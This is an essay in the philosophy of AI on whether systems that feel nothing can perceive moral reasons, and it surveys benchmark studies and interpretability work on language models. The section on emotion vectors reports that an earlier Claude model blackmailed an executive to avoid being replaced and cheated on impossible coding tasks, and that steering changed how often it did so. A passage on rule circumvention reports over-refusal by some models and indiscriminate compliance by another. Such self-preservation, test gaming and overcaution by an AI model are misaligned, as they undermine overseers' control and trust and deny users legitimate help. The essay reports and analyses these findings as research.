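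Kaitlyn and Thea are both conscious, so their cases show only that a conscious being can have particular beliefs and desires without feeling them. To argue that a being that feels nothing could have beliefs and desires, Semler relies on theories that define them by what they represent or what they do. If those theories are right, her conclusion is plausible.

The helper is also an awkward example because it is moved by the thought that helping is right, but on Arpaly's view Huck Finn responds to moral reasons without thinking that helping is right. Semler also says that a nonconscious agent could want other people to be well off. Such an agent would be a better example, because the stranger's need could be its reason for helping.

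Regulative control by itself is easy to achieve. The word detector changes its label when the words change, and a thermostat responds to the temperature. The important question is whether a system's decisions change *with the moral reasons*. To test this, we need cases in which those reasons conflict with other things that could be guiding the system. If it objects to cruel remarks only when it expects its evaluators to approve, its reason is more likely to be their approval than the victim's distress.

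Semler defends the possibility of nonconscious moral agents. In her January 2025 doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, she concluded that artificial moral agents are possible in principle but that none yet existed, because large language models and reinforcement-learning systems had no mental states and lacked both responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding. Newer systems might do better on some of her criteria, and experiments can partly test whether they do.

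### Véliz on feeling the pull of reasons

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that no system without sentience, which she defines as at least the capacity to experience pleasure and pain, could respond to moral reasons. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A consideration can be a reason for an agent only if it matters to that agent.
2. Nothing can matter to a being that feels nothing.
3. So a being that feels nothing can't respond to reasons. It can only follow instructions.

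She imagines a robot that sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. In her view, the person's struggle isn't a reason for the robot, because the robot has no desires and no idea what it is like for one's arms to hurt. It has only an instruction to help in such cases. She says that for a system that feels nothing, values would be "items on a list", perhaps with numbers to show their importance.

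The first step seems right, at least in one sense. The supervisor notices that his remark will humiliate the trainee, but her humiliation doesn't matter to him in the way that would make it a reason to stop. But "matter" could mean that someone has feelings about a thing or that it guides what they do in the way described above. If it means having feelings, the first step assumes what Véliz needs to prove. If it means guiding what someone does, the second step is doubtful without an explanation of why a system that feels nothing couldn't be guided in that way.

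Véliz supports the second step with a Humean view of motivation, on which beliefs alone can't move anyone to act morally. She also cites David Shoemaker, who holds that without emotional investment all of an agent's options would be on an equal footing. But a chess program ranks its possible moves without feeling anything, so its options aren't on an equal footing. Hume also thought that some passions are so calm that people mistake them for reason. A Humean can accept that motivation requires desire and still deny that every desire must be felt.

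Véliz's best answer is that the chess program's goals aren't its own. She thinks that even a zombie that behaved exactly like a person couldn't endorse a goal by feeling approval of it. This explains why feeling might matter to owning a goal, but people don't always endorse goals by feeling approval. Someone can think carefully about whether to keep caring for a difficult relative, decide that she should, and feel only tiredness.

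Semler replies that Véliz mistakes the usual case for the only possible one. People usually feel the force of moral reasons, but they can also reason with detachment. Semler thinks that if we discovered that a woman had made a series of flexible and sensible moral decisions without being influenced by feelings, we wouldn't conclude that she was unresponsive to reasons. Ben's calm objection to the remark would be a small example of such a decision. But Véliz could say that the woman and Ben have both felt pleasure and pain before, and draw on what they learned.

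In another of Véliz's examples, a woman asks a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that the zombie is responding to her reason if it has never felt pain. Some people are born unable to feel physical pain, and it would be odd to say that one of them couldn't move his foot for her sake. Véliz can accept this, because she requires only some experience of pleasure or pain, and he may have felt sad or lonely. But if he can understand the woman's pain from what he has learned about it, it isn't obvious why he must also have had some unrelated unpleasant experience.

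She also argues that instructions can at best be proxies for moral reasons. A programmer who wanted to stop a robot from causing suffering might tell it not to make people cry. The robot would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccination, but others would always be missing. This is a good objection to a system that tracks tears, but it doesn't show that feeling solves the problem, because feelings respond to proxies too. A parent may be distressed when his child cries at the clinic, even though he knows the injection will do her good. He does the right thing because he understands what the tears do and don't indicate in this case. A system might understand this without feeling the distress.

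Véliz adds that we can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with reasons. The algorithms that advertise poor-quality colleges to vulnerable people, for example, can't wonder whether this is wrong or look for more ethical work. This is true of the narrow systems she describes, but a language model will often change its answer when someone gives it an argument in ordinary words. Whether that counts as persuasion depends on whether the model responds to the quality of the argument or only to the person's insistence.

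Her case is partly practical, since she fears that the people who design and use algorithms will escape blame if we treat the algorithms as moral agents. This is a good reason to hold those people responsible, but it isn't evidence that a system can't respond to reasons. Parents can be responsible for a child's behaviour even though the child also responds to reasons. She also thinks punishing a robot would be mere theatre, because it values nothing. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will sometimes make mistakes, and that useful ones would need to interpret human blame and respond to it properly. A robot could do that by correcting its behaviour, whether or not blame made it feel bad.

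The same disagreement appears in the literature on moral responsibility. Neil Levy holds that responsibility requires only access consciousness, in which information is available for an agent to use when deliberating and acting. He thinks what experiences feel like makes no difference. Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, argues against this on ethical, epistemic and neuroscientific grounds. If Levy is right, a system could be morally responsible without feeling the pull of any reason.

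### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser ask whether it would be wrong to use autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. According to *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), they think existing objections depend too much on shortcomings that might disappear. They look for an objection that would still apply if the technology improved.

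Semler reports an argument that robots can't replicate moral judgement because nobody can codify morality in rules, so nobody can program a robot to deliberate morally. She answers that this problem comes from how people program machines, not from a lack of consciousness. A network that learns from examples doesn't need a programmer to write the rules. But its settings are still a finite set of numbers that determine its output, so if it handled every case correctly, morality would be codifiable, though not in a form that anyone could read or teach. Tsu defends the particularist view that rules play no essential role even in how people perceive moral properties.

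Their other argument applies even to machines that make moral decisions as well as people do. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short paper that argues against it, states their conclusion that deploying such weapons would still be wrong because they can't act for the right reasons. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whoever makes life-and-death decisions in war should make them for the right reasons.
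2. Acting for a reason requires either a belief and a desire, or an attitude of taking something to count in favour of an action.
3. Machines can't have any of these.
4. So there is a serious moral objection to letting machines make such decisions, however good the decisions are.

They support the first step with examples of soldiers. One is a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity, but kills only legitimate targets. Another is a sociopath who is unmoved by moral reasons. Even if both soldiers follow every rule, it seems wrong for an army to send them to kill people.

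The sociopath is a closer comparison for a machine than the racist, who acts for a terrible reason while the machine supposedly acts for none. But our unease about the sociopath may have other sources. We may doubt that he would keep following the rules when nobody was watching, or feel that an army shouldn't encourage his indifference. To test the first step fairly, we have to imagine that he is completely reliable and that fighting does him no harm. Some unease probably remains, but it is much weaker.

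The second step fits Semler's account well enough, since recognising something as a reason means taking it to count for or against an action. The third step is the most doubtful. If belief and desire depend on what a state does and represents, a machine could have them in principle, though existing machines may not. In later work that Semler cites, Jenkins and Purves joined Brian Talbot in arguing that robots can't act for reasons because they lack consciousness. Semler objects that they don't explain why consciousness is necessary. In *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, Jenkins and Purves (2016) also find it plausible that robots will lack capacities, such as empathy, that people need to make moral decisions. But not every decision-maker may need the capacities that people do.

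Purves, Jenkins and Strawser allow that their objection to using autonomous weapons could be outweighed, for example if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. They also accept the odd consequence that their objection applies to an advanced landmine that might spare civilians, but not to an ordinary one that kills whoever steps on it, because only the advanced mine chooses whom to kill. They think the advanced mine's ability to spare civilians still counts strongly in its favour.

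The landmine example suggests that the first and third steps are hard to combine. If the advanced mine is only a device, its lack of reasons seems no worse than a bullet's, and we should ask about the reasons of the people who laid it. If it is enough of an agent that we can criticise how it chooses, we need a stronger argument that it can't choose for reasons. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser could reply that the mine replaces a soldier who would have chosen for reasons, and that this replacement is itself a loss.

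That reply is more convincing about the meeting than about the battlefield. Suppose a filter on the team's messages blocks the supervisor's next joke without treating the trainee's humiliation as a reason. The trainee is as well protected as if Ben had persuaded the supervisor not to send it. She might reasonably value Ben's help more, because it shows that her humiliation matters to him, but she would have no reason to want the filter switched off.

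## What tests of moral sensitivity in language models show

A filter that blocks the supervisor's next joke might be responding to his aim, the insulting words in his earlier jokes, or some other feature nobody has noticed. Most tests of language models can't distinguish these possibilities, because the test cases point out what matters morally. In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found only one that gave models something like a raw stream of information. They compare the usual method to doing 99% of the work for the model and then testing it on the last 1%.

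If a test case reads, "A supervisor uses a compliment to humiliate a frightened trainee," a model that calls this cruel may only be responding to the words "humiliate" and "frightened". Given a transcript of the meeting instead, it would have to work out for itself that the compliment was mockery. So a model could succeed on the usual cases by tracking features that merely correlate with moral properties. Success is also little evidence about whether models treat anything as a reason. About half of the papers asked models to justify their verdicts, but Snoswell and colleagues found none that checked whether the verdicts were based on those justifications.

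### Two experiments comparing models with people

In *Discerning What Matters* (2026), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues tried to test moral sensitivity more directly. Like Semler, they use the term to mean the ability to identify what is morally relevant in a situation. They tested six models from 2024 and early 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3.

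Each model read 12 vignettes, or short written cases, from four published collections. For each case it had to:

1. list the morally relevant features
2. divide 100 points among them according to importance
3. say why each feature matters
4. reach an overall judgement
5. say what further information would help.

Twenty-two lay people did the same for three cases each. Then 590 lay assessors compared pairs of answers, without knowing who or what had written them, and said which did each task better.

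The researchers then repeated the experiment with 12 new cases developed from unpublished stories. GPT-4o removed morally loaded language from the stories, and a moral philosopher chose the best 12 of the 30 results. This time professional philosophers also wrote answers, and 586 assessors took part.

To turn the assessors' choices into scores, Kilov and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of ranking competitors from pairwise contests. It gives each competitor a score β and estimates the probability that assessors will prefer A's answer to B's as:

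P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

The lay respondents' score is set at 0, so a model with a score of 0 would win half of its pairings with them. With a score of −0.35, assessors would prefer the model's answer in about 41% of pairings, which is 1 / (1 + e^0.35). The table gives the scores for identifying morally relevant features, with the percentages in brackets. A dash means the model did not differ significantly from the lay respondents.

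| | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 (58%) | – |
| o1 | 0.24 (56%) | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 (54%) | −0.14 (47%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 (53%) | −0.35 (41%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | −0.21 (45%) |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

On the published cases, four of the six models beat the lay respondents, and no model did significantly worse on any of the five tasks. On the new cases, no model beat the lay respondents at identifying features, and three did worse. Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighing the features. But no model differed significantly from the lay respondents in giving reasons for the features or in reaching a clear conclusion.

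We would expect this if some models had relied partly on loaded words, as the word detector did in the first workplace. They would then have succeeded on the published cases partly by tracking correlates, and the new cases would better test whether they track base features. Asking a model to give reasons and reach a conclusion comes closer to testing whether it treats those features as reasons. But a model can write that humiliation counts against a remark without giving humiliation any weight when it decides what to do.

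### What else could explain the reversal

The experiments differed in more than loaded language. The published cases may have been in the models' training data, but the new ones were not. The cases were also about different events, and different people answered and assessed them. Most assessors lived in the United States or Canada for the published cases and in the United Kingdom for the new ones. Another problem is that GPT-4o helped with the rewriting and might have cut details it didn't recognize as important. It was one of the three models that didn't fall behind on the new cases, but so was Llama 3.3, which had no part in the rewriting.

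The human answers were also better than typical ones. Several people answered each case, and the researchers kept the best answer, favouring extensive and persuasive justifications, whereas they used each model's first answer. This makes the models' lead on the published cases more impressive and their deficit on the new ones less serious. Claude might have beaten an average lay answer on both sets of cases.

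Style may have influenced the assessors, as Kilov and colleagues acknowledge. The assessors also disagreed with one another fairly often. On average, 72% of them sided with the majority on a given comparison in the first experiment, and 73% in the second. A majority is always at least half, and if groups of eight to twelve people decided by tossing coins, the larger side would average between 61% and 64%. The assessors therefore agreed more than they would have by chance, but not by much.

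Surprisingly, the philosophers scored no better than the lay respondents on any task. Perhaps training in moral philosophy doesn't help people notice what matters in everyday situations. Or perhaps lay assessors can't recognise a better answer, in which case they may have underrated some of the models too. Twelve cases, all about dealings between individuals, are too few to show which explanation is right.

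### Tests of models from 2026

Some of the same researchers have since built MORPH-1K, a collection of 1,000 cases, and used it to test eight models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*). A model lists the morally relevant features of a case, then lists them again after the researchers add something irrelevant, such as a short emotional story, extra details or an unrelated chat. A program converts the features into strings of numbers that represent their meaning and uses these to measure how similar the two lists are.

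The highest possible similarity is 1. Lists for unrelated cases averaged 0.61, presumably because moral considerations tend to sound alike. With the irrelevant material added, the eight models' averages ranged from 0.80 to 0.86. A much smaller model, included as a check, scored close to the level for unrelated cases in several conditions. So the newer models seem to identify the same considerations when irrelevant material is added, although most listed a different number of features.

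A model's lists can be stable without being good. As the researchers point out, a model that gave the same generic answer to every case would pass. The measure could also miss an important omission. Suppose that in the trainee's case, nine of the ten features on one list have close matches in the other, with a similarity of 0.86, but the tenth, perhaps the fear in her laugh, has no match better than 0.60. The average similarity is still 0.83.

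The MORPH-1K cases also differ from the ones that the earlier models struggled with. GPT-5.4 wrote them, and the researchers favored those that scored highest on a dictionary of moral words because they wanted clear examples. In the earlier experiment, they had removed such words. MORPH-1K therefore shows that newer models can hold on to features that the wording makes plain, but not that they can find less obvious ones.

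Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, re-examined MoReBench, a collection of dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. Strong models' analyses typically covered between 60% and 75% of these points, but an analysis can be good without mentioning everything that belongs in a list. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to list points as the philosophers had, an automated judge found that GPT-5.4's lists covered 88% of the philosophers' points, compared with 68% for its analyses of the same cases. Claude Opus 4.6's lists covered 89%, compared with 71% for its analyses.

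The models' lists also included points that the philosophers had left out. In comparisons covering 100 cases and 11 models, points about humiliation or shame appeared only in a model's list 47 times and only in a philosopher's list 4 times. This is an encouraging sign that a model could identify what happened to the trainee.

However, Llama 3.2 3B, a far smaller model, covered 81% of the philosophers' points when it wrote lists, but only 54% when it wrote analyses. If a weak model does almost as well as a strong one, the task may mainly test whether a model can name the considerations that usually come up in that kind of dilemma. Someone could produce a good list for "a manager's joke about a junior colleague" without seeing which items mattered in a particular meeting.

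Neither of these studies compares the newer models with people on cases that lack loaded language, so it is unclear whether the gap between models and people persists. The studies do support the claim that newer models can name many base features given in a written description. Zhu and Lazar add that their results don't settle whether models judge for the right sort of reasons.

### Changing the wording but not the moral facts

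Language models have also had trouble when a case's wording changes but its moral facts don't, which is the kind of test that would expose the word detector. Kilov and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman, who found that models with "superhuman" scores on an ethics dataset changed their verdicts when they reworded the cases. The AI company Imbue later reported that GPT-4 got most of a set of reworded scenarios right. Among its mistakes, it judged it safe to poke someone an inch to the right of the bridge of the nose, where the eye is. This looks like ignorance of a base feature rather than of why it matters. People also made many mistakes on the same scenarios, often because they misread them or had different cultural assumptions.

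Other effects of wording are harder to excuse. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which models consistently favoured inaction and tended to answer "no" more often than "yes". A model with a strong enough tendency to answer "no" would do so both when asked whether Ben should speak up and when asked whether he should keep quiet. Its answers would depend on the form of the question, which isn't even correlated with the moral reasons.

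In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put a mildly emotional story, for instance about a foul smell or a pleasant picnic, before otherwise unchanged moral cases. Even when the right choice was obvious, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run instead of ignoring them, unpleasant stories made Llama 3.2 3B over 30% less likely, on average, to choose the act that followed a moral rule. The stories generally affected the three small models more than GPT-4.1, which showed no significant effect in several of the tests. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help. Letting them reason before answering reduced the effect in the obvious cases but didn't remove it.

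The reasoning produced by one small model, Qwen3-4B, included the possibility that a story about an untidy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood and so might affect the user's decision. This suggests the model may have gone wrong by predicting what a person would do rather than treating base features as reasons.

MORPH-1K used the same written stories, and its much larger models still listed similar features. The two results would be compatible even if the models were the same size, because a model might list the victim's injuries both times but give them less weight after reading about a foul smell.

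### Condemning an act and helping with it

*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* describes tests of GPT-4o, o1-Preview and GPT-5 on harmless acts that people strongly condemn. Psychologists use such acts to study moral dumbfounding, in which people keep condemning something after they have run out of reasons. The models' judgements resembled people's but were slightly more lenient. The best predictor of whether a model called an act wrong was how bothersome, rather than how harmful, it rated the act.

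This result makes it harder to show that the models track base features. If an act really is harmless, the fact that it bothers people may be only a correlate of wrongness. But people who condemn eating a dead pet may think it disrespectful, and disrespect could be a base feature that a question about harm would not reveal.

GPT-5 consistently condemned the acts, but often helped with them when the researchers asked. It always refused in a comparison case where the user stated a malicious aim. The researchers treat the help it gave as a failure to turn moral judgement into conduct. That may be premature, because a tolerant person can think it wrong to eat a dead dog, but also think that it is the owner's business and tell him how long to cook it. To show that GPT-5 ignored a reason it accepted, we would need cases in which the wrongness of the act clearly counts against helping. It would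 be much better evidence if GPT-5 condemned the supervisor's remark as cruel and then wrote him another.

Models from 2026 differ a great deal in what they will help with. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports on a benchmark of requests to break moral rules, such as rules about honesty. Claude Opus 4.7 complied with 24% of them, while xAI's Grok 4.2 carried out requests that other models refused. Frequent refusal does not show that a model acts on moral reasons, since a filter that blocked every message would also refuse all of these requests.

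### Lazar's case for morally informed perception

Seth Lazar, a philosopher who worked on several of these studies, gives the most favourable assessment in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026). He says that until about 2022, AI systems were nowhere near the "morally-informed perception" that even rudimentary moral skill requires, and that the best models now appear to have it. He supports this with his group's experiments and with a test that anyone can try. If you give a capable model a personal dilemma or a public policy question, he says, its answer will almost certainly be more sophisticated and sensible than most people's.

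Lazar uses "morally informed perception" to mean roughly the ability to pick out morally relevant facts. This is close to attentional moral perception, which doesn't require anyone to experience an act as cruel. His claim is about tracking base features, and the studies of newer models give it some support. But he goes too far when he says that models beat humans, including philosophers, at identifying these features in written cases. In the experiments by Kilov and colleagues, philosophers answered only the new cases. No model did significantly better on those cases than the lay respondents, who did about as well as the philosophers.

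Written cases are also an odd test of perception, because the writer has already decided what to include. Lazar accepts this, saying that anyone who has reduced a real situation to fewer than 500 words has done almost all the work of moral sensitivity. His group has labelled 190 first-person video clips for a more demanding test, but it has no human scores for comparison, and he makes no definite claim about how well models do with images.

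Another of his group's projects comes closer to testing whether models treat features as reasons. The researchers wrote series of seven statements, each containing more than the last of something that counts in favour of an option, such as the number of people rescued. If a model treats that number as a reason, it should choose the rescue over a fixed alternative more often as the number rises. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for this kind of coherence, compared with 10% for a model without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Lazar warns that such stated preferences may not match what models would actually choose, and he thinks the best models should do better.

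His group also asked models to help people get around rules. Some of the rules were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, while in other cases a refusal would clearly have been justified. The GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whatever the rule, and Grok was willing to help in both kinds of case. Claude and Gemini were better at distinguishing the two, though they too refused some reasonable requests. This is a better test of acting on moral reasons than a refusal rate, because the researchers changed the reasons and checked whether the models' behavior changed with them. Even so, a model might distinguish the cases by features that merely accompany unjust rules.

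### Why good answers don't reveal feeling

Suppose a future model passed every test of this kind, noticing the fear in the trainee's laugh and refusing to write anything that would humiliate her, however we worded the case. We still wouldn't know whether it felt anything, because the tests record what a subject says and does, and a subject might say and do the same things without feeling anything. Ana and Ben, for example, could list the same features, reach the same verdict and make the same objection, although only Ana is indignant.

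Behaviour can be good evidence of feeling. If a dog whimpers and won't put weight on one leg, we can infer that it is probably in pain, partly because it can't have learned to do this from descriptions of injured dogs. A language model, however, has learned from a huge amount of text by people who have feelings and who often write about what bothers them and what they condemn. It could learn from this text that the two go together. So whether or not anything bothers the model, we would expect the finding that ratings of botherness predict condemnation.

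The same problem affects what models say about themselves. Harvard's Ash Center reports a study by Sarah Hubbard, David Kidd and Andrei Stupu in which four leading models said they felt conflicted about hard ethical choices but then chose decisively. The mismatch is a reason to be wary of such statements, but hesitant choices wouldn't have shown that the models felt conflicted either, since a model could also learn from text how conflicted people choose.

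Poor results don't show a lack of feeling either. Peter, who opposes sexism but misses subtle examples of it, has feelings, and so presumably did the philosophers who performed no better than lay people. Unpleasant stories affect models' choices, but this may not be a sign of feeling. Shaw and colleagues point to similar effects in people, who in one experiment were less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. A bad mood may explain the effect in people, whereas an unpleasant story might make certain answers more probable in a model because, in the text it learned from, people often behave badly after unpleasant experiences.

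Lazar asks whether moral competence in a system that feels nothing would be a counterexample to sentimentalism. It would count against the claim that a system needs its own feelings to reach that level of competence. But to use a model as the counterexample, we would need separate evidence that it feels nothing, because its test scores can't show that. A sentimentalist could also reply that the model's competence came from the feelings of the people whose writing it learned from, much as Nora's competence might come from Ana's feelings.

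## What each theory of emotion implies for AI systems

Suppose a later version of the software in the meeting reads transcripts as well as Ben does. It identifies the supervisor's aim and the trainee's fear, labels the remark "cruel" because of them, and refuses to draft another like it. We can't tell from its answers whether it feels anything, so we'll assume it doesn't. Theories of emotion disagree about what it would be missing.

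### Verdicts on a system that feels nothing

| Theory | Could the software represent the cruelty? | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions track values (Prinz) | Yes, in a state with the right function | What training selected the state for |
| Emotions represent values by how they feel (Montague, Taylor) | Not as indignation does, though perhaps in a belief | Whether it has beliefs |
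| Emotions are perceptual experiences of value (Tappolet, Döring) | Perhaps in a judgement, but with no experience to support it | Whether it can infer cruelty from base features |
| Emotions are felt bodily attitudes (Deonna and Teroni) | Perhaps, since people grasp an offence before they feel the emotion | Whether anything could replace the felt stance |
| Emotions depend on concerns (Roberts, Müller) | Perhaps in a judgement, but not as something that matters to it | Whether it has concerns |

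The tracking account is the most favourable to the view that AI could perceive moral properties, but it is hard to say what function a state in the software would have. Training might give a state a function as natural selection does, by preserving it because of what it helps the software do. But if people labelled the training examples, a state that responded to what those people call cruel would have done at least as well as one that responded to cruelty. The two states would respond differently only where the labellers were wrong, and there training would favour the one that matched their mistakes. So a tracking theorist can say that software could represent cruelty, but can't infer from its high scores that it does.

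On the views that tie evaluative content to feeling, the software might still believe that the remark was cruel, and it could support this with reasons, as Ben does. It would be worse off where reasons can't settle the question, as Döring thinks they can't with jokes. If some kinds of cruelty are like that, the software would have to guess.

In the attitudinal theory, it may be easier to find a substitute for the body than for feeling. Mitchell's example of Fred, a paralysed man moved by a view of the Alps, suggests that an emotional stance might consist partly in a readiness to attend to certain things. After the remark, the software might search for the supervisor's earlier jokes, give more weight to the trainee's messages, and become harder to persuade to help the supervisor. Whether this unfelt stance would evaluate the remark depends on why a felt stance does. Deonna and Teroni later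 answer that a felt stance does so because it responds to evidence of an offence. Feeling plays little part in that answer, so they would need a further reason to deny that the software's stance was an evaluation.

Roberts and Müller would ask whether the software cares about anything. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that AI systems have implicit values, in that they prefer some responses to others, but no drive of their own. Nothing a user types can support or threaten the system's continued existence, so the situation doesn't affect the system and has no valence for it.

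This is a reason to doubt that a chatbot fears for itself. But Ana's concern for the trainee isn't a concern for her own survival, so a system with no stake in surviving might have concerns like hers. Having such a stake also wouldn't guarantee concern for others. *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes iCub robots that move more cautiously as their batteries run down, although nobody programmed them to be anxious. Such a robot has something to lose, in a thin sense, but could still be indifferent to everyone in the meeting. Müller counts preferences as concerns, so the preferences that AI systems supposedly have might meet his definition. But he also thinks that an emotion is a felt frustration or satisfaction of a concern, and the software would have no such feeling.

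### Reward signals and value estimates

People sometimes compare the numbers used in training AI systems with pleasure and pain. In reinforcement learning, a *reward signal* is a number that scores what a system has just done. Training adjusts the system's settings so that it becomes more likely to do things that earn high scores. Some systems also learn a *value estimate*, which predicts how much reward will follow from a given situation. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the next three rewards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, the value of the situation is the expected total of:

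r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose a system is playing a maze game in which the next two steps each lose 1 point and the third wins 10 points and ends the game. With γ = 0.9, the value of its position is −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2. If the system had estimated 5, training would raise the estimate.

This resembles Carruthers's example of the unexpectedly delicious apple. But the reward signal may not be a state of the system. Williams (2026) points out in *Do bots feel bad?* that in reinforcement learning, the signal comes from outside a language model and changes its settings directly. The model doesn't need an internal state that represents the reward.

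Reward also depends on what developers can measure. For chatbots, this often includes which of two replies people prefer. Li and colleagues observe that such a model gets no information about whether a comforting reply comforted anyone. It learns only which phrases people rate highly. If the raters had been the colleagues who laughed at the meeting, they might have rated the supervisor's joke highly.

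A value estimate has this problem too, and it has another because it combines everything into a single number. It might be low because a remark is cruel, because the remark contains a spelling mistake, or because the raters dislike long answers. If developers had a reward that fell when, and only when, a remark was cruel, a tracking theorist could argue that the estimate represented cruelty. But developers would already need a reliable way to detect cruelty to build that reward.

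An experiment by Han and colleagues, which Williams describes, shows how easily we can mistake success for something more. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to move through a maze of emojis, some of which earned a reward and some a penalty. The model's internal activity showed nearly opposite patterns when it reached the two kinds of emoji. These patterns also distinguished success from failure on unrelated problems, such as school mathematics. When the researchers strengthened the penalty pattern, the model expressed doubt about its answers, went back over its reasoning and refused more requests. This happened even in copies that had not been trained on the maze, so the researchers concluded that the maze training had used an existing pattern.

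Han and colleagues call this a "functional welfare axis", an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals. Williams replies that progress towards a goal often doesn't bring pleasure. A calm chess player can follow who is winning without enjoying it, and people often become more anxious as they get closer to what they want. The difference between progress and moral value is even clearer. If a model's goal were to write the most humiliating compliment it could, this estimate would presumably rise as the compliment got crueller.

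### Emotion vectors in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for representations of emotions. As a language model processes text, it turns each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers as follows:

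1. They listed 171 words for emotions and related states, including "afraid", "desperate" and "indignant".
2. They had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each word, in which a character feels that emotion.
3. They averaged Claude's activations over the stories for each emotion.
4. They subtracted the average across all the emotions, which left a pattern specific to each one.
5. They removed parts of the pattern that also varied in emotionally neutral text.

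Sofroniew and colleagues call the results "emotion vectors". The main way the vectors differ has a correlation of 0.81 with how pleasant or unpleasant people rate the emotions. The researchers don't find this surprising, since even a simple program that maps the meanings of words might produce a similar arrangement. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports similar correlations, 0.83 and 0.76, in two open-weight models.

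The vectors respond to situations as well as emotional words. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the user still sounded happy. A detector of frightened words would not have responded to the change. The model seems to have registered the danger, which is the formal object of fear.

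Another example is closer to Ana's indignation. A user asked for features that would keep young, lower-income players spending money on a game with elements of chance. The "angry" vector was active while Claude listed the ways these features would exploit vulnerable people, and less active once Claude had refused. But because Claude was describing the wrong at the same time, the example doesn't show whether the "angry" pattern helped it recognise the exploitation or, as Müller would expect of anger, only followed from that recognition.

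Researchers may also be detecting a topic instead of an evaluation. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) notes that a model that only recognised the word "rejected" could produce the same signal as one that represented something as bad. The paper therefore compares prompts that share a topic but have opposite valence, and finds that the effect reverses more often than expected by chance. This helps to separate good news from bad, but it does not show whether a model distinguishes a moral wrong from a misfortune.

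### What changing the vectors did

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by adding them to Claude's activations or subtracting them, a method called steering. In one test, Claude repeatedly chose between two activities from a set of 64. Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude read about an activity made it choose that activity more often, and adding the "hostile" vector had the opposite effect.

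Steering also changed how Claude behaved under pressure. In one fictional scenario, Claude works for a company and learns from emails that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test. Without steering, the earlier version blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. Adding a little of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and adding a little of the "calm" vector lowered it to zero. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Claude cheated about 5% of the time with the "desperate" vector strongly suppressed and about 70% of the time with it strongly increased. Sometimes the text Claude wrote showed no sign of desperation.

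Other results don't fit a simple division into good and bad feelings. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Adding "loving" made Claude more likely to encourage a user who believed their paintings predicted disasters. Reducing "nervous" increased blackmail, and Claude then expressed few moral reservations about it.

These experiments show that the vectors influence morally important conduct, but not that they help Claude respond to moral reasons, because the executive had the same claim not to be blackmailed in every trial. If anything, desperation made Claude less responsive to a reason it could otherwise act on, as it can do to people. To test whether anything like indignation helps a model recognise wrongs, researchers could suppress the "indignant" and "angry" vectors and see whether the model still picked out cruel remarks in unfamiliar settings. This would resemble the experiment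 that is so hard to run on people, since it would block the emotion-like state and leave most other processing alone. But a failure would be hard to interpret, because the model might have lost its knowledge of what makes people indignant, which Nora could use without feeling anything.

Steering can also be a crude tool. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering models towards joy left their writing mostly coherent (8.45 out of 10), while steering them towards anger made it close to gibberish (2.43). The paper suggests that strong steering may put a model into states it never otherwise enters. This worry applies less to Sofroniew and colleagues' results on blackmail, which came from weaker steering and mostly readable reasoning.

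In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) traced some of the parts of a model that produce emotional language. By adjusting those parts directly, they got the model to express a chosen emotion 99.65% of the time. This control over how the model expresses an emotion doesn't show that the model feels it, since an actor can also express grief without feeling it.

### Whether these are emotions

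Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on those of people under the influence of an emotion. They claim that Claude represents emotion concepts and that these representations affect what it does, but they don't conclude that it feels anything. They also point out differences from human emotion. Claude has no body, and these representations mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. The researchers found no convincing sign of a mood that persists through a conversation, though they can't rule one out.

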